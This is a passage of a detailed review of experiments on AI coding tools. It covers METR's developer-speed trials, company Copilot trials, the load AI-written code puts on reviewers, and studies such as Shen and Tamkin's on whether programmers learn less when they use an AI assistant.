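Willison, who favors the tools, had another explanation, which was that programmers need a lot of practice before AI speeds them up much. But the researchers found that people who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the rest, and that nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours. Fifty hours is little more than a working week, though, so the trial can't rule out a gain that takes months to appear.

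The projects' high standards probably also mattered. In preliminary tests on some of the same projects, an agent working alone often got the main function right but left out documentation, tests or the required formatting. Developers had to add these before a colleague would accept the change. The problem persisted with models newer than those of early 2025. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent agents' changes that passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests.

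The researchers expected AI to help more on new, small projects and in unfamiliar code, and better models to help even in old projects. Fortune applied the result much more broadly, linking it to the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that AI will improve only 4.6% of the tasks in the US economy, but 16 people maintaining their own open-source projects are a narrow basis for any view of the whole economy.

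### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers were moving to agents. The trial had 57 developers with a median of ten years' experience, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that the data had become unreliable.

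| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign here means that tasks took less time. Some reposts have misread METR's phrase "a speedup of −18%" as a slowdown. Others make the opposite mistake, and *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog commentary, criticizes posts that present the update as proof of an 18% productivity boost. Both of the later intervals include zero.

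The +19% and −18% estimates are also not fully comparable, because only ten of the original 16 developers returned. The estimated saving was smaller for new developers than for returning ones, even though some of the new developers worked on smaller and newer projects, where the first trial's explanations predict a larger saving. The confidence intervals overlap so much that this difference may be due to chance.

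METR thinks the data understate the gain, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI saves her 20% overall. If she keeps those four out of the trial so that she can be sure of using AI on them, the trial will show no saving.

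Other problems arose after tasks were randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the longest tasks, unaided work looks faster than it is. Developers who ran an agent on one task while working on another also found it hard to say how long either had taken, and this error could go in either direction. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away regardless of their views on AI.

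METR's conclusion that the true saving is probably larger depends on developers holding back the tasks that AI really does speed up, which the trial data can't confirm or rule out. METR's first trial showed that developers can misjudge AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. They may still know which tasks it helps with most, even if they overrate how much it helps. METR also relied on conversations with participants in judging that developers were likely to be faster with AI by early 2026.

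### What the refusals mean

Bloggers have taken the refusals as a sign that developers rely on AI so much that they won't work without it. The developers may depend on it because they have lost some of their ability to do the job by hand. They may also be able to do the job perfectly well by hand but prefer not to, or they may have a realistic idea of how much longer it would now take without AI.

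The developers' comments that METR quotes could support any of these readings. One developer was torn about joining the second trial because "I really like using AI!" Another avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours and that would take 20 by hand, which was reasonable if the estimate was right. A third compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber, which suggests a preference for AI but doesn't show that the developer had become less able to work without it.

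An earlier trial suggests that dependence may not be the whole explanation. In September 2022, Microsoft gave a random half of a group of developers access to GitHub Copilot. It ended the experiment early, in April 2023, because developers in the other half were asking for access. Almost none of those developers had used Copilot at work, so they could hardly have come to depend on it.

How much salary people say they would give up to keep AI tools doesn't show which explanation is right either, because a person might pay to avoid tedious work, slow work or work she can no longer do. The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep the tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because an AI model estimated the salaries and partly because the employer gets most of the benefit of faster work.

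Separate experiments could help show why some developers refuse to work without AI. To test whether AI saves them as much time as they expect, researchers could pay them enough to accept a set of fixed tasks, assign AI at random, and measure the time saved. If it saves little, the refusals reflect taste or misjudgment. Researchers could also vary the pay. A developer who wants more money only for jobs that take longer by hand is asking to be paid for the extra time, while one who wants more for every job without AI dislikes working that way.

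Showing dependence requires a comparison over time. METR has published data that include unaided work times for the ten developers who took part in both trials, so anyone could check whether they had become slower at comparable tasks. The evidence would be weak, because there are only ten people, no comparison group of developers who abstained from AI, and many missing tasks. But it would bear on skill loss more directly than the refusals do.

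### Newer estimates

METR has since tried a design that doesn't ask anyone to work without AI. Its November 2026 pilot compared Fable 5 with the older Opus 4.6 and gave everyone the same task, making a program that trains a language model run faster. METR estimated the speed-up from the newer model at about 1.8 times. Nobody could hold back a task, and refusal was less of a problem because both groups had a capable tool.

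This design measures only the gain from one model to the next. If working with Opus 4.6 was no worse than working unaided on this task, the newer model's total gain was at least 1.8 times. That condition seems likely to hold for a task on which a computer can score every attempt, but the pilot had no unaided group to confirm it. A single research task is also weak evidence about maintaining a million lines of old code.

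Other recent measurements suggest large gains but don't time programmers on fixed jobs. Epoch AI looked at the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked AI models how long an experienced developer would have needed to write each accepted change by hand. By these estimates, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of working days. The estimates could be too high, and the contributors chose what to work on with agents in mind. METR estimated in a November assessment, summarized by Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, but this concerns the company's research rather than an individual's speed.

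The skeptics were probably right that AI did not speed up experts working on large projects they already knew, the setting METR studied in early 2025. That is unlikely to still be true of most programmers, given what agents can now do alone, but no one has soundly measured how much time experienced programmers save when working on their own code.

### What the large company trials found

The biggest randomised trials are older and measured a different outcome, the number of tasks developers completed each week. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer, covering 4,867 developers in 2022 and 2023. The companies offered Copilot, then a completion tool, to randomly chosen developers first and to the others later. Developers who used it completed 26% more tasks a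 week, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points (a 95% interval of about 6% to 46%).

Many people who got the offer ignored it. At Microsoft only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails raised that to 42.5%. The researchers therefore compared everyone who had the offer with everyone who didn't, and scaled up the difference. If an offer raised a group's output by 4% and its use of Copilot by 40 percentage points, they would estimate that Copilot raised output by 10% among people who used it because of the offer. This avoids comparing keen adopters with everyone else, but the scaling magnifies the noise as well as the effect.

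A "task" in these trials was a pull request, a set of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review. METR's researchers object to counting pull requests because AI can lead people to split the same work into more pieces. Cui and colleagues reply that norms within a company keep the size of a pull request fairly stable. Their argument is reasonable for a completion tool, which didn't much change how people divided their work, but it would be harder to defend for agents.

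Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt Copilot and gained more from it, although the researchers call the evidence on seniority suggestive, and it comes only from Microsoft. This fits METR's finding that AI helped least where people knew the code best, but it conflicts with Daniotti and colleagues' study of public code, in which experienced developers made all the measurable gains. The company trials are better evidence for the tools of 2022 and 2023 because they used random assignment. The public code data run to the end of 2024 and use time on GitHub as the measure of experience, so the trials and the public data may cover different groups of developers.

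Smaller experiments with set exercises also found time savings. In a trial at Google with 96 engineers, those with AI were about 21% faster on a complex task, according to *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), but the result was less statistically certain after the researchers controlled for other factors. In an early experiment, developers using Copilot wrote a basic web server about 56% faster. Models had probably seen many such servers in training, and few professionals spend much of their time writing them.

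### The load on reviewers

If less experienced programmers submit more code, someone has to check it. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in open-source projects owned by Microsoft, in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*. Copilot's first version, released in June 2021, officially supported five languages, including Python and JavaScript. They compared projects in those languages with projects in others, such as Java and C++, for a year before and a year after the release. For example, if reviewing rose by 8% in the Python projects and 2% in the Java ones, they would attribute the extra 6 points to Copilot.

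Pull requests rose 4.3% in the supported languages. For a given number of pull requests, contributors also made 2.4% more follow-up changes before the code was acceptable. The least active quarter of contributors made 43.5% more commits (a commit is a saved set of edits). The most active quarter, whom the researchers call core contributors, reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits. This 19% is unrelated to METR's, which measures time. A person can make fewer commits because she is reviewing, working on another project or saving her edits less often.

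Xu and colleagues think core contributors wrote less code because they spent more time reviewing, but the increase in reviewing seems too small to explain the whole drop. They estimate that each core contributor reviewed about ten more pull requests a year, on top of 166, and made 164 fewer commits, out of 976. Ten reviews would have to be extremely slow to take up a sixth of a year's coding time. People selected for being unusually active in one year also tend to be less active in the next, whatever tools they have, and the comparison with other languages removes this effect only if it was equally strong there. In the main statistical model, the 95% interval for the rise in core contributors' reviewing relative to everyone else's just includes zero.

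*The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (2024), another analysis of Copilot and open-source projects, found contrary evidence. Core developers increased their contributions after Copilot arrived, and by more than peripheral developers did. In both analyses, though, code from people less familiar with a project took more work to integrate, with more revisions in one and longer coordination in the other.

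Agents seem to have made this worse. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 300 million work events, including code changes and calendar entries, at 718 companies that adopted AI tools at different times. Both assistants and agents increased coding. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision, so part of the gain never reached the finished software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang in which AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. Because companies choose when to adopt, this evidence is weaker than a randomised trial, but it covers far more ordinary work than METR's trial of 16 developers, and it supports reviewers' complaints about their workload.

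Speed doesn't measure skill, because a developer who finishes a job 18% sooner may understand every line of the change or be unable to explain any of it. The slowdown of early 2025 isn't good news for skill either, since developers spent part of their time with AI waiting for output and cleaning it up. METR timed people working without AI to compare those tasks with the ones done with AI, not to find out whether the same people were getting worse at working without it.

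## The experiment on developers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how AI assistance affects what programmers learn. They gave 52 Python programmers two small programming tasks that required a library none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant for help. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI, and the group with the assistant did clearly worse.

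Judy Hanwen Shen did the research through a fellowship program at Anthropic, where Alex Tamkin works. None of the participants had any skill with the library to lose, so the trial is evidence about skills people have yet to learn, even for those who had been programming for a decade. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that a professional can be an expert in one area and a learner in another. When the paper on the trial came out in January 2026, many people on social media treated it as proof that AI makes programmers stupid, which is a broader claim than the trial tested.

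### The library and the tasks

The library, Trio, is for programs that do several things at once, such as a web server that handles many downloads. Ordinary Python code runs one step after another, so a program that waits two seconds for a reply does nothing else in the meantime. With Trio, one function can wait while others run.

In one of the two tasks, participants wrote a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran. One of those functions waited 2.1 seconds and then printed "Hello World!" A simplified solution looks like this:

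```python
import trio

async def timer():
    for second in range(1, 4):
        await trio.sleep(1)
        print(second)

async def delayed_hello():
    await trio.sleep(2.1)
    print("Hello World!")

async def main():
    async with trio.open_nursery() as nursery:
        nursery.start_soon(timer)
        nursery.start_soon(delayed_hello)

trio.run(main)
```

`async def` marks a function that can pause, and `await` marks the point where it pauses and lets other functions run. The "nursery" is a block that doesn't end until every function started inside it has finished. `start_soon` starts a function and moves on without waiting for it. The program prints 1, 2, the greeting and 3, and takes about three seconds. Running the two functions one after the other would take 5.1 seconds.

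According to Trio's *Tutorial*, everyone forgets an `await` at some point. If the timer's `await` is missing, the program prints 1, 2 and 3 immediately, and the only clue is a warning that something "was never awaited". A programmer who writes `start_soon(timer())`, with an extra pair of parentheses, gives Trio the wrong kind of object and gets an error. To fix either mistake without help, she has to work out what the unfamiliar words do.

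In the other task, participants wrote a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. They also had to find somewhere to store the results, because `start_soon` doesn't return anything.

The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points, on seven ideas that the tasks required. Some questions were about concepts, such as what happens to a parent function when a function it started fails with an unhandled error (Trio passes the error up to the parent). Others asked participants to predict what a piece of code would do or to find the fault in it. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code because they didn't want participants to lose points for syntax errors, which a web search can fix.

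### The pilots and the trial

Shen and Tamkin ran four pilot studies first, and had trouble getting people not to use AI. In a pilot with 39 people, 35% of the no-AI group used it anyway. In the next, with 107 people and a sterner warning, about 25% still used it, for both the coding and the quiz. People who do paid tasks online have an ordinary reason to hurry, so this isn't necessarily a sign of dependence on AI.

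Rule-breaking of this kind can hide a real effect. If AI lowers quiz scores by 15 points and a third of the no-AI group codes with it anyway, the measured gap shrinks to about 10 points. If people also use AI on the quiz, the scores become a poor measure of what they learned. Shen and Tamkin moved to another platform that let them record participants' screens, and in two pilots of 20 people each they confirmed that the no-AI group followed the rules.

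The recordings revealed other problems. Some participants scrolled through the quiz and found the answer to one question in the wording of another, so the researchers split the quiz over several pages. In the last pilot, only 60% of the no-AI group finished the tasks in time, compared with 90% of the AI group. Several had got stuck on Python syntax unrelated to Trio, so the researchers added syntax hints to the instructions. The gap in quiz scores in that pilot was very large (d = 1.7). Small pilots tend to overestimate effects, so Shen and Tamkin planned the main trial around an effect half that size, and registered the plan and the marking scheme in advance.

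For the main trial, the researchers invited 58 people through the crowd-work platform and paid each a flat $150. All had used Python for more than a year, wrote it at least weekly and had tried AI coding tools. The researchers excluded one of the 53 who finished for leaving four quiz questions blank, so each group had 26 people.

Everyone did a short warm-up exercise without AI, then had up to 35 minutes for the two Trio tasks. Both groups had written instructions, examples and web search. The AI group also had a chat assistant beside the code editor, running on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The assistant had access to the participant's code and could write a complete, correct solution on request. The researchers told everyone that a quiz would follow, but also told them to work as fast as they could.

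### Scores and speed

The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz and the no-AI group about 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The effect size was d = 0.738, which means that if scores follow a bell curve, the average person who worked without AI did better than about 77% of those who had it. The p-value was 0.010, so if the assistant made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about one trial in a hundred.

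With 26 people in each group, the size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about one to seven points out of 27, so the true loss could be slight or very large.

Shen and Tamkin report a gap of 4.15 points out of 27 and give this as 17%, but it is 15.4%. Rounding can't explain the difference, since averages that round to 50% and 67% must be at least 16 percentage points apart. Anthropic's chart shows the no-AI group at about 65%, which fits 15.4% better. Anthropic's summary also uses the phrase "scored 17% lower", which is misleading because the gap is 15 to 17 percentage points, and 50 is about 25% lower than 67. Shen and Tamkin posted a second version of the paper on 1 February and listed corrections to a link and to the table comparing the two groups, but not to this figure. The error is small compared with the uncertainty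 from having so few participants.

The groups weren't perfectly matched. Before the trial, six people in the no-AI group and three in the AI group got full marks on a five-question test of asynchronous programming, the general technique behind Trio. The AI group, however, was faster in the warm-up. Differences like these are normal in groups of 26. When Shen and Tamkin adjusted for warm-up time, the effect hardly changed (d = 0.725).

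The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on code reading. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score, but the recordings suggest a plausible explanation. The median participant ran into three errors in the no-AI group and one in the AI group. The no-AI group also met many more errors caused by misunderstanding Trio, such as the missing `await`, and had to fix them without an assistant. This is the incidental learning that Mehra and colleagues described, and one would expect it to teach debugging.

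The AI group rated their own learning lower than the no-AI group rated theirs, although both groups enjoyed the task. One participant in the AI group said the assistant had made them lazy about reading the introduction to Trio, and another was surprised to have learned nothing about how `start_soon` works. The AI group judged their learning more accurately than the developers in METR's first trial judged their speed, though they gave their ratings just after a hard quiz.

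The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the no-AI group in about 25, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.391). This is poor evidence that AI saves no time. Everyone with AI finished, but four people in the no-AI group reached the 35-minute limit before completing the second task, so it is unknown how long they would have taken.

Some people in the AI group used the assistant slowly. A few spent up to 11 minutes in total writing questions to it, and nine retyped its code by hand. Another nine pasted the code, four did some of each, and four mostly wrote their own. Goedecke, a software engineer who favors AI tools, calculates in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that the AI group was about 25% faster without the retypers. Goedecke is right that most programmers would paste. But the retypers chose to retype, and people who do that may be slower or more careful in general,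 so dropping them makes the two groups less comparable. The retypers scored about the same as the people who pasted, which supports the idea that thinking matters more for learning than time spent.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people in the AI group into six patterns of use.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average score | Average time |
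|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Progressive reliance | Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeated AI debugging | Kept asking the assistant to fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Generation, then comprehension | Got the code, then asked about it until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
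| Code with explanations | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Conceptual questions only | Asked how Trio works and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

The twelve people who relied on the assistant to write or repair their code scored about 33% on average. The twelve who asked it to explain things averaged about 69%, close to the no-AI group's score, so on these figures the AI group's lower average came from the half who relied on it for code.

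Some of the practical advice drawn from this experiment misstates its results. Participants who asked only conceptual questions had a lower average score than two other groups and were slower than those who delegated the work to AI. UT Austin's *AI & Our Work* incorrectly says they scored higher than every other group and finished fastest.

People who delegated work to the assistant learned less than those who asked it questions, but the way they used it may not be the cause. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned access to the assistant, not how people used it. Fan notes that stronger or more motivated learners may have been the ones who chose to ask for explanations.

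The trial could have produced the same scores even if the way people used the assistant made no difference. Suppose the assistant lowered everyone's score by 15 percentage points. Suppose also that the twelve stronger programmers, who would have averaged 84% without it, liked to understand things and asked it questions, while the twelve weaker ones, who would have averaged 48%, had it do the work. With the assistant, the two halves would have averaged 69% and 33%, as they did in the trial. Without it, the 24 would have averaged 66%, which is about what the no-AI group scored.

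Individual scores varied enough to make this possible. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, which would put the average of the better half of any group about 33 points above that of the worse half. The example is extreme, though, because it requires almost all the strong programmers to choose to ask questions, and a mixture of ability and habit is more likely.

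The best evidence that habit mattered comes from the four people who relied on the assistant more as they went. They asked it questions during the first task and delegated the second, and they did badly on the quiz largely because they had learned none of the ideas in the second task. Their ability was the same in both tasks, so it can't explain the difference in what they learned. But they may have begun to delegate because the second task was too hard or because they were running out of time, and four people is a very small sample.

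The highest score, 86%, is the average of two people. With a standard deviation of 21 points, such an average can easily be 15 points off by chance. Shen and Tamkin also labelled patterns as high-scoring or low-scoring according to their average scores, which would make the contrast look sharper than it is. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that the patterns don't establish a cause. To separate the effect of habit from that of ability, researchers would also have to assign how participants use the AI, for example by giving some of them an assistant that explains Trio but doesn't write code.

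### Objections to the comparison

*Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* (2026), a blog post and the fullest criticism of the trial, argues that the two groups' conditions were too different to compare. Programmers normally work in editors that complete code and point out mistakes, but the trial's interview platform seems to have had no such help. The AI group could ask the assistant for forgotten syntax, while the no-AI group had to look it up. On this view, the trial compared programmers who had tools with programmers who had none, and put the second group under more stress.

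The last pilot supports the point about syntax. But a handicap and extra stress should have lowered the no-AI group's quiz scores, and that group scored higher. The objection could still hold in another way, because people without editor help may have read the instructions and examples more closely than they would at work, and so learned more Trio. The trial can't rule this out because it had no third group with a normal editor and no AI.

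The reviewer also doubts that people learn from errors, because the participants who kept asking the assistant to debug their code met many errors and scored worst. But they asked the assistant to fix their errors, while the no-AI group fixed their own, so the result fits Shen and Tamkin's explanation better than it fits the objection.

sicpers.info's *Opinionated Read*, by a programmer named Graham, complains that the trial would be hard to repeat. Shen and Tamkin don't name the platform, describe the assistant's instructions only as a prompt to be an intelligent coding assistant, and give sample questions instead of the whole quiz. This is a fair complaint, although they did publish their notes on every recording. Graham also argues that programmers with one to three years' experience finished much faster with AI and learned just as much. Only four participants had so little experience,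 two in each group, so their results can't support any conclusion.

Shen and Tamkin don't seem to have replied to these critics. Their paper and Anthropic's summary had already acknowledged several of the criticisms, including that the groups were small, that the experiment used a single short task, and that an immediate quiz may not predict lasting skill.

### How far the result carries

Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for seven years or more, though press reports often present the result as a warning about junior staff. InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* refers to "52 junior engineers", and Anthropic itself called them "mostly junior". Some of the 29 may have held junior jobs, since years of coding can include school and hobbies. The no-AI group had the higher average at every level of experience. This suggests that being new to the material mattered more than being new to programming,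 but the groups were too small to establish it. An experienced programmer who takes up an unfamiliar library with an assistant may learn as little about it as a recent graduate does.

The trial doesn't show that a programmer would get worse at what she already knows. InfoQ quotes the writer Tom Smykowski making a similar point, that the trial covered only things that were new to people.

The quiz came minutes after the coding, so it may have measured memory of the past half hour more than skill. The gap could shrink once people used Trio at work and looked things up as needed. It could also grow, since Bjork found that practice that feels hard tends to produce lasting learning. Nobody retested the participants a week later, so there is no evidence for either outcome.

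The instruction to be quick probably affected the AI group more, because they could use the assistant to save time. One participant wrote that the time limit had left less time than usual to understand the code. Participants received a flat fee, so they had no reason to learn Trio beyond the quiz, whereas a developer who will have to maintain her code for years has a strong one. Managers who count finished tasks also reward speed, though, so the experiment was similar to some workplaces in that respect.

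Goedecke objects that GPT-4o was already old when the paper appeared, but its age matters little for these tasks because it could solve both completely. A better model might have given better explanations to the people who asked for them, but it could hardly have done more for those who delegated the tasks.

Shen and Tamkin expect completion tools and coding agents to cause larger losses in skill than the chat assistant in their trial, though the trial didn't test this. A chat assistant responds only when asked, and some participants reread the instructions and rewrote their questions before asking. Completion tools don't require a question, and people using a coding agent also see fewer errors. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent in July 2026, but it measured whether people understood their own code, which it distinguishes from learning a skill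 that carries over to other code.

Shen and Tamkin care about debugging mainly because people who supervise AI need to catch its mistakes, which was Bainbridge's concern about plant operators. The quiz tests this ability only indirectly, because participants looked for faults in short snippets without tools, whereas a supervisor at work could run the program, search the documentation and ask a second model to review it.

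Goedecke raises a different objection, that people who learn less from each task may still learn more overall if they do more tasks. He imagines AI users learning 75% as much per task as other programmers, which is about the ratio in the trial, where the AI group scored 50% and the other group 67%. At that rate, AI users would have to do a third more tasks to keep up. In the trial, they took 23 minutes instead of 25, so they could have done only about 9% more in the same time. The delegators would have had to do about 70% more tasks, but they took 19.5 minutes, so they could have done only about 28% more.

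These sums use quiz scores to measure learning, which is crude because some participants could have answered some of the questions before they started. A coding agent can save far more time than two minutes in 25, so the results might differ at work. Goedecke doubts that speed fully makes up for not working through code by hand, and suggests that engineers may one day have to spend a fifth of their time studying their own codebases to keep up their skills.

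## Other experiments on learning with and without AI

Shen and Tamkin tested a chat assistant, while Balepur and colleagues tested a coding agent in July 2026 with 54 computer science students at two US colleges. Most were graduate students. On average, the students had been programming for five years and coding with AI for 16 months.

Each student had up to 50 minutes to build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe, in which players place two symbols per turn on a five-by-five board and win by filling a row or column. Half, chosen at random, worked with Aider, an open-source agent that edited their files, summarised each change and let them accept or reject it. The other half had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and offered only syntax help and snippets of a few lines. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1. The researchers gave the second group a limited chatbot rather than no AI because people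 in no-AI groups often use it anyway, as Shen and Tamkin had found in their pilots.

The agent users built more complete games in less time. The researchers then gave each student an unannounced test of 12 questions about their own code.

| Question about the student's own code | Agent | Syntax chatbot | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which names and elements does it contain? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
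| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| What does this piece do? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

Guessing between two snippets would score 50%, so the agent users barely recognised their own code. The gap between the groups was widest on this test, but it is the least informative about skill, since people naturally recognise what they have typed. It is more worrying that the agent users were worse at explaining what their code did. The groups did equally well at predicting the effect of a change, which is probably the task closest to a maintainer's work. The agent users may have learned how the game behaved by playing it, or the questions may have been too easy. The agent users also had more code to remember, because their JavaScript files averaged 125 lines against the other group's 83, and those with shorter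 files understood them better.

Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to extend their game with a new way to win, colored symbols and a reset button, using only the syntax chatbot. The agent users did about 4 percentage points better, with a 95% interval from 16 points worse to 24 points better. In the researchers' statistical model, the difference is small because agent users gained about 18 points from starting with a better program but lost about 20 from understanding it less. Researchers can't randomly assign how well students understand their code, so these two estimates depend on the model's assumptions.

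Scores on a background quiz predicted how well chatbot users built the game, but not how well agent users did. A teacher grading only the games could hardly have told the strong agent users from the weak ones, though the strong students still understood their code better. How students reviewed the agent's work may also have mattered. Seven students who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, while six who let changes through by sending the next request averaged 62%. However, those seven had stronger backgrounds and still scored below the chatbot group's average.

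The agent users knew they understood less but still preferred the agent. The trial tested them only on their own small program, minutes after they finished it.

### ChatGPT against a search engine

A September 2026 trial, reported in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026), tested memory after a delay. The 55 participants, first-year computer science students in Sydney, had 30 minutes to write three functions in C. One group could use ChatGPT, running GPT-4.5, and the other could use Google with its AI features switched off. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the code and the Google group 69%.

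Both groups then answered ten questions from memory, some about general programming ideas and some about details of what they had just submitted. The ChatGPT group scored 41% and the Google group 53%. When they answered the same questions online 48 hours later, they scored 39% and 52%. The effect sizes, 0.71 and 0.77, are close to the 0.74 in Shen and Tamkin's trial.

The gap stayed about the same over two days, but two things weaken the evidence from the second quiz. Answering questions helps people remember, so the first quiz may have slowed forgetting in both groups. The students also knew that a follow-up was coming.

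For one quiz question, students had to recall a line of their own code. After 48 hours, 41% of the ChatGPT group couldn't recall any, compared with 4% of the Google group. However, programmers seldom need to recite code they wrote days earlier, and students didn't have to write new code in the quiz. On average, students in the ChatGPT group attributed 45% of their submitted code to themselves, compared with 81% in the Google group.

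The ChatGPT users spent about 16 minutes on the tasks, and the others spent about 24. Bergh and Vassar didn't adjust for time because ChatGPT had changed how long people spent. That is the right choice for measuring ChatGPT's total effect, but the results don't show whether the ChatGPT users learned less per minute or just stopped sooner.

### What followed the first trial

The earliest well-known trial found no such loss. In 2023, Kazemitabaar and colleagues taught Python to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 over ten sessions. Some had a code generator that ran on Codex, an early OpenAI model with the same name as today's coding agent. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) summarises the results. The generator raised scores during practice by 1.67 standard deviations, a very large effect. On a test taken without it straight afterwards, its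 users scored 61.3% and the others 62.9%. A week later there was still no significant difference in overall correctness, and the generator's users had a marginal lead at modifying code.

After each code-writing exercise, the learners had to modify code by hand, so the generator took over only part of their practice. The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate loss, since with about 35 people per group it could miss a difference of almost half a standard deviation.

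Larger studies have mostly found the same. Bassner and colleagues randomly assigned 452 beginners at the Technical University of Munich to do a 90-minute Java exercise with ChatGPT, with a tutor called Iris that gives hints, or without AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise. On a supervised test without AI, their gains were within 0.07 standard deviations of those of the group that had worked alone. The analysis covered only 275 of the 452 students, and the comparison could be off if different kinds of students dropped out of each group.

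*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser et al., 2026) pooled ten studies of programming courses with 1,069 learners. Where students could also use AI in the exam, those who had learned with it scored 0.76 standard deviations higher than those who had learned without it. Where the exam barred AI, the difference was −0.06, with a 95% interval from −0.36 to 0.24. Reported gains from learning with AI may therefore reflect only its use in the exam.

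The average near zero is reassuring, but results varied a lot between studies, so it could combine gains in some classes with losses in others. Six of the ten studies didn't assign students at random. The search for studies ended in early December 2025, before Shen and Tamkin published and before the two 2026 trials, one with an agent and one with C.

### Trials outside programming

People who learn less with AI may have practised less, or they may have grown used to instant answers and given up sooner without them. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested the second explanation with fraction problems. In their main experiment, 585 American adults solved three easy problems alone, then 11 harder ones. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar with every solution ready. The researchers then removed it without warning and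 set three more problems. The AI group solved 71% of these and the others 77%, a small effect (d = 0.20). The AI group also skipped slightly more problems (10% against 7%), but chance could explain that difference.

An earlier experiment in the same paper found a much wider gap, 57% against 74%, but it excluded people who solved too few problems at the start. This biased the comparison, because weak solvers with AI could get answers from it and stay in, while those without it were excluded. The later experiment avoided this by excluding people based on their results on problems that everyone worked on without AI.

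The loss was greatest among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. All groups had done about equally well on three easy problems beforehand, though that is a crude measure of ability. The 6-point gap probably reflects missed practice on the harder problems, or annoyance at losing the AI, rather than skill loss, because adults don't forget how to subtract fractions in 15 minutes. Participants also received the same pay regardless of effort.

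The best-known school trial is by Bastani and colleagues, who gave 839 Turkish high school students mathematics practice followed by an exam without AI. Some practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a guarded version that gave teacher-written hints and withheld answers, and some without AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice and 17% worse in the exam than students without AI, according to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026). The 17% is a relative fall, about 5 points out of 100 by Contractor and Reyes's figures. The guardrails prevented this harm, and students with the guarded version did almost exactly as well in the exam as those without AI.

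Other trials found no harm. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, had 1,174 adults in Argentina diagnose a fictional company's problem and propose a solution in an email to their boss. Those with a GPT-4.1 assistant wrote much better emails. When they then answered questions about the case without it, they did no worse than the others, and the less educated did slightly better (0.17 standard deviations). But the questions came immediately and concerned the same case. Participants whose assistant had explained the cause of the problem only had to remember it, so the result doesn't show that they could diagnose another company's problem.

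Contractor and Reyes found learning gains in a trial that gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who could use AI for the task scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later (0.28 and 0.21 standard deviations). They spent as long on the task as the other students, but more of that time reading and searching and less of it writing.

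### Why the results differ

| Trial | Learners | Tool | Tested without AI | When | AI group's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 computing students | Coding agent | Questions on own code; extending it (syntax chatbot allowed) | Minutes later | Lower; no clear difference |
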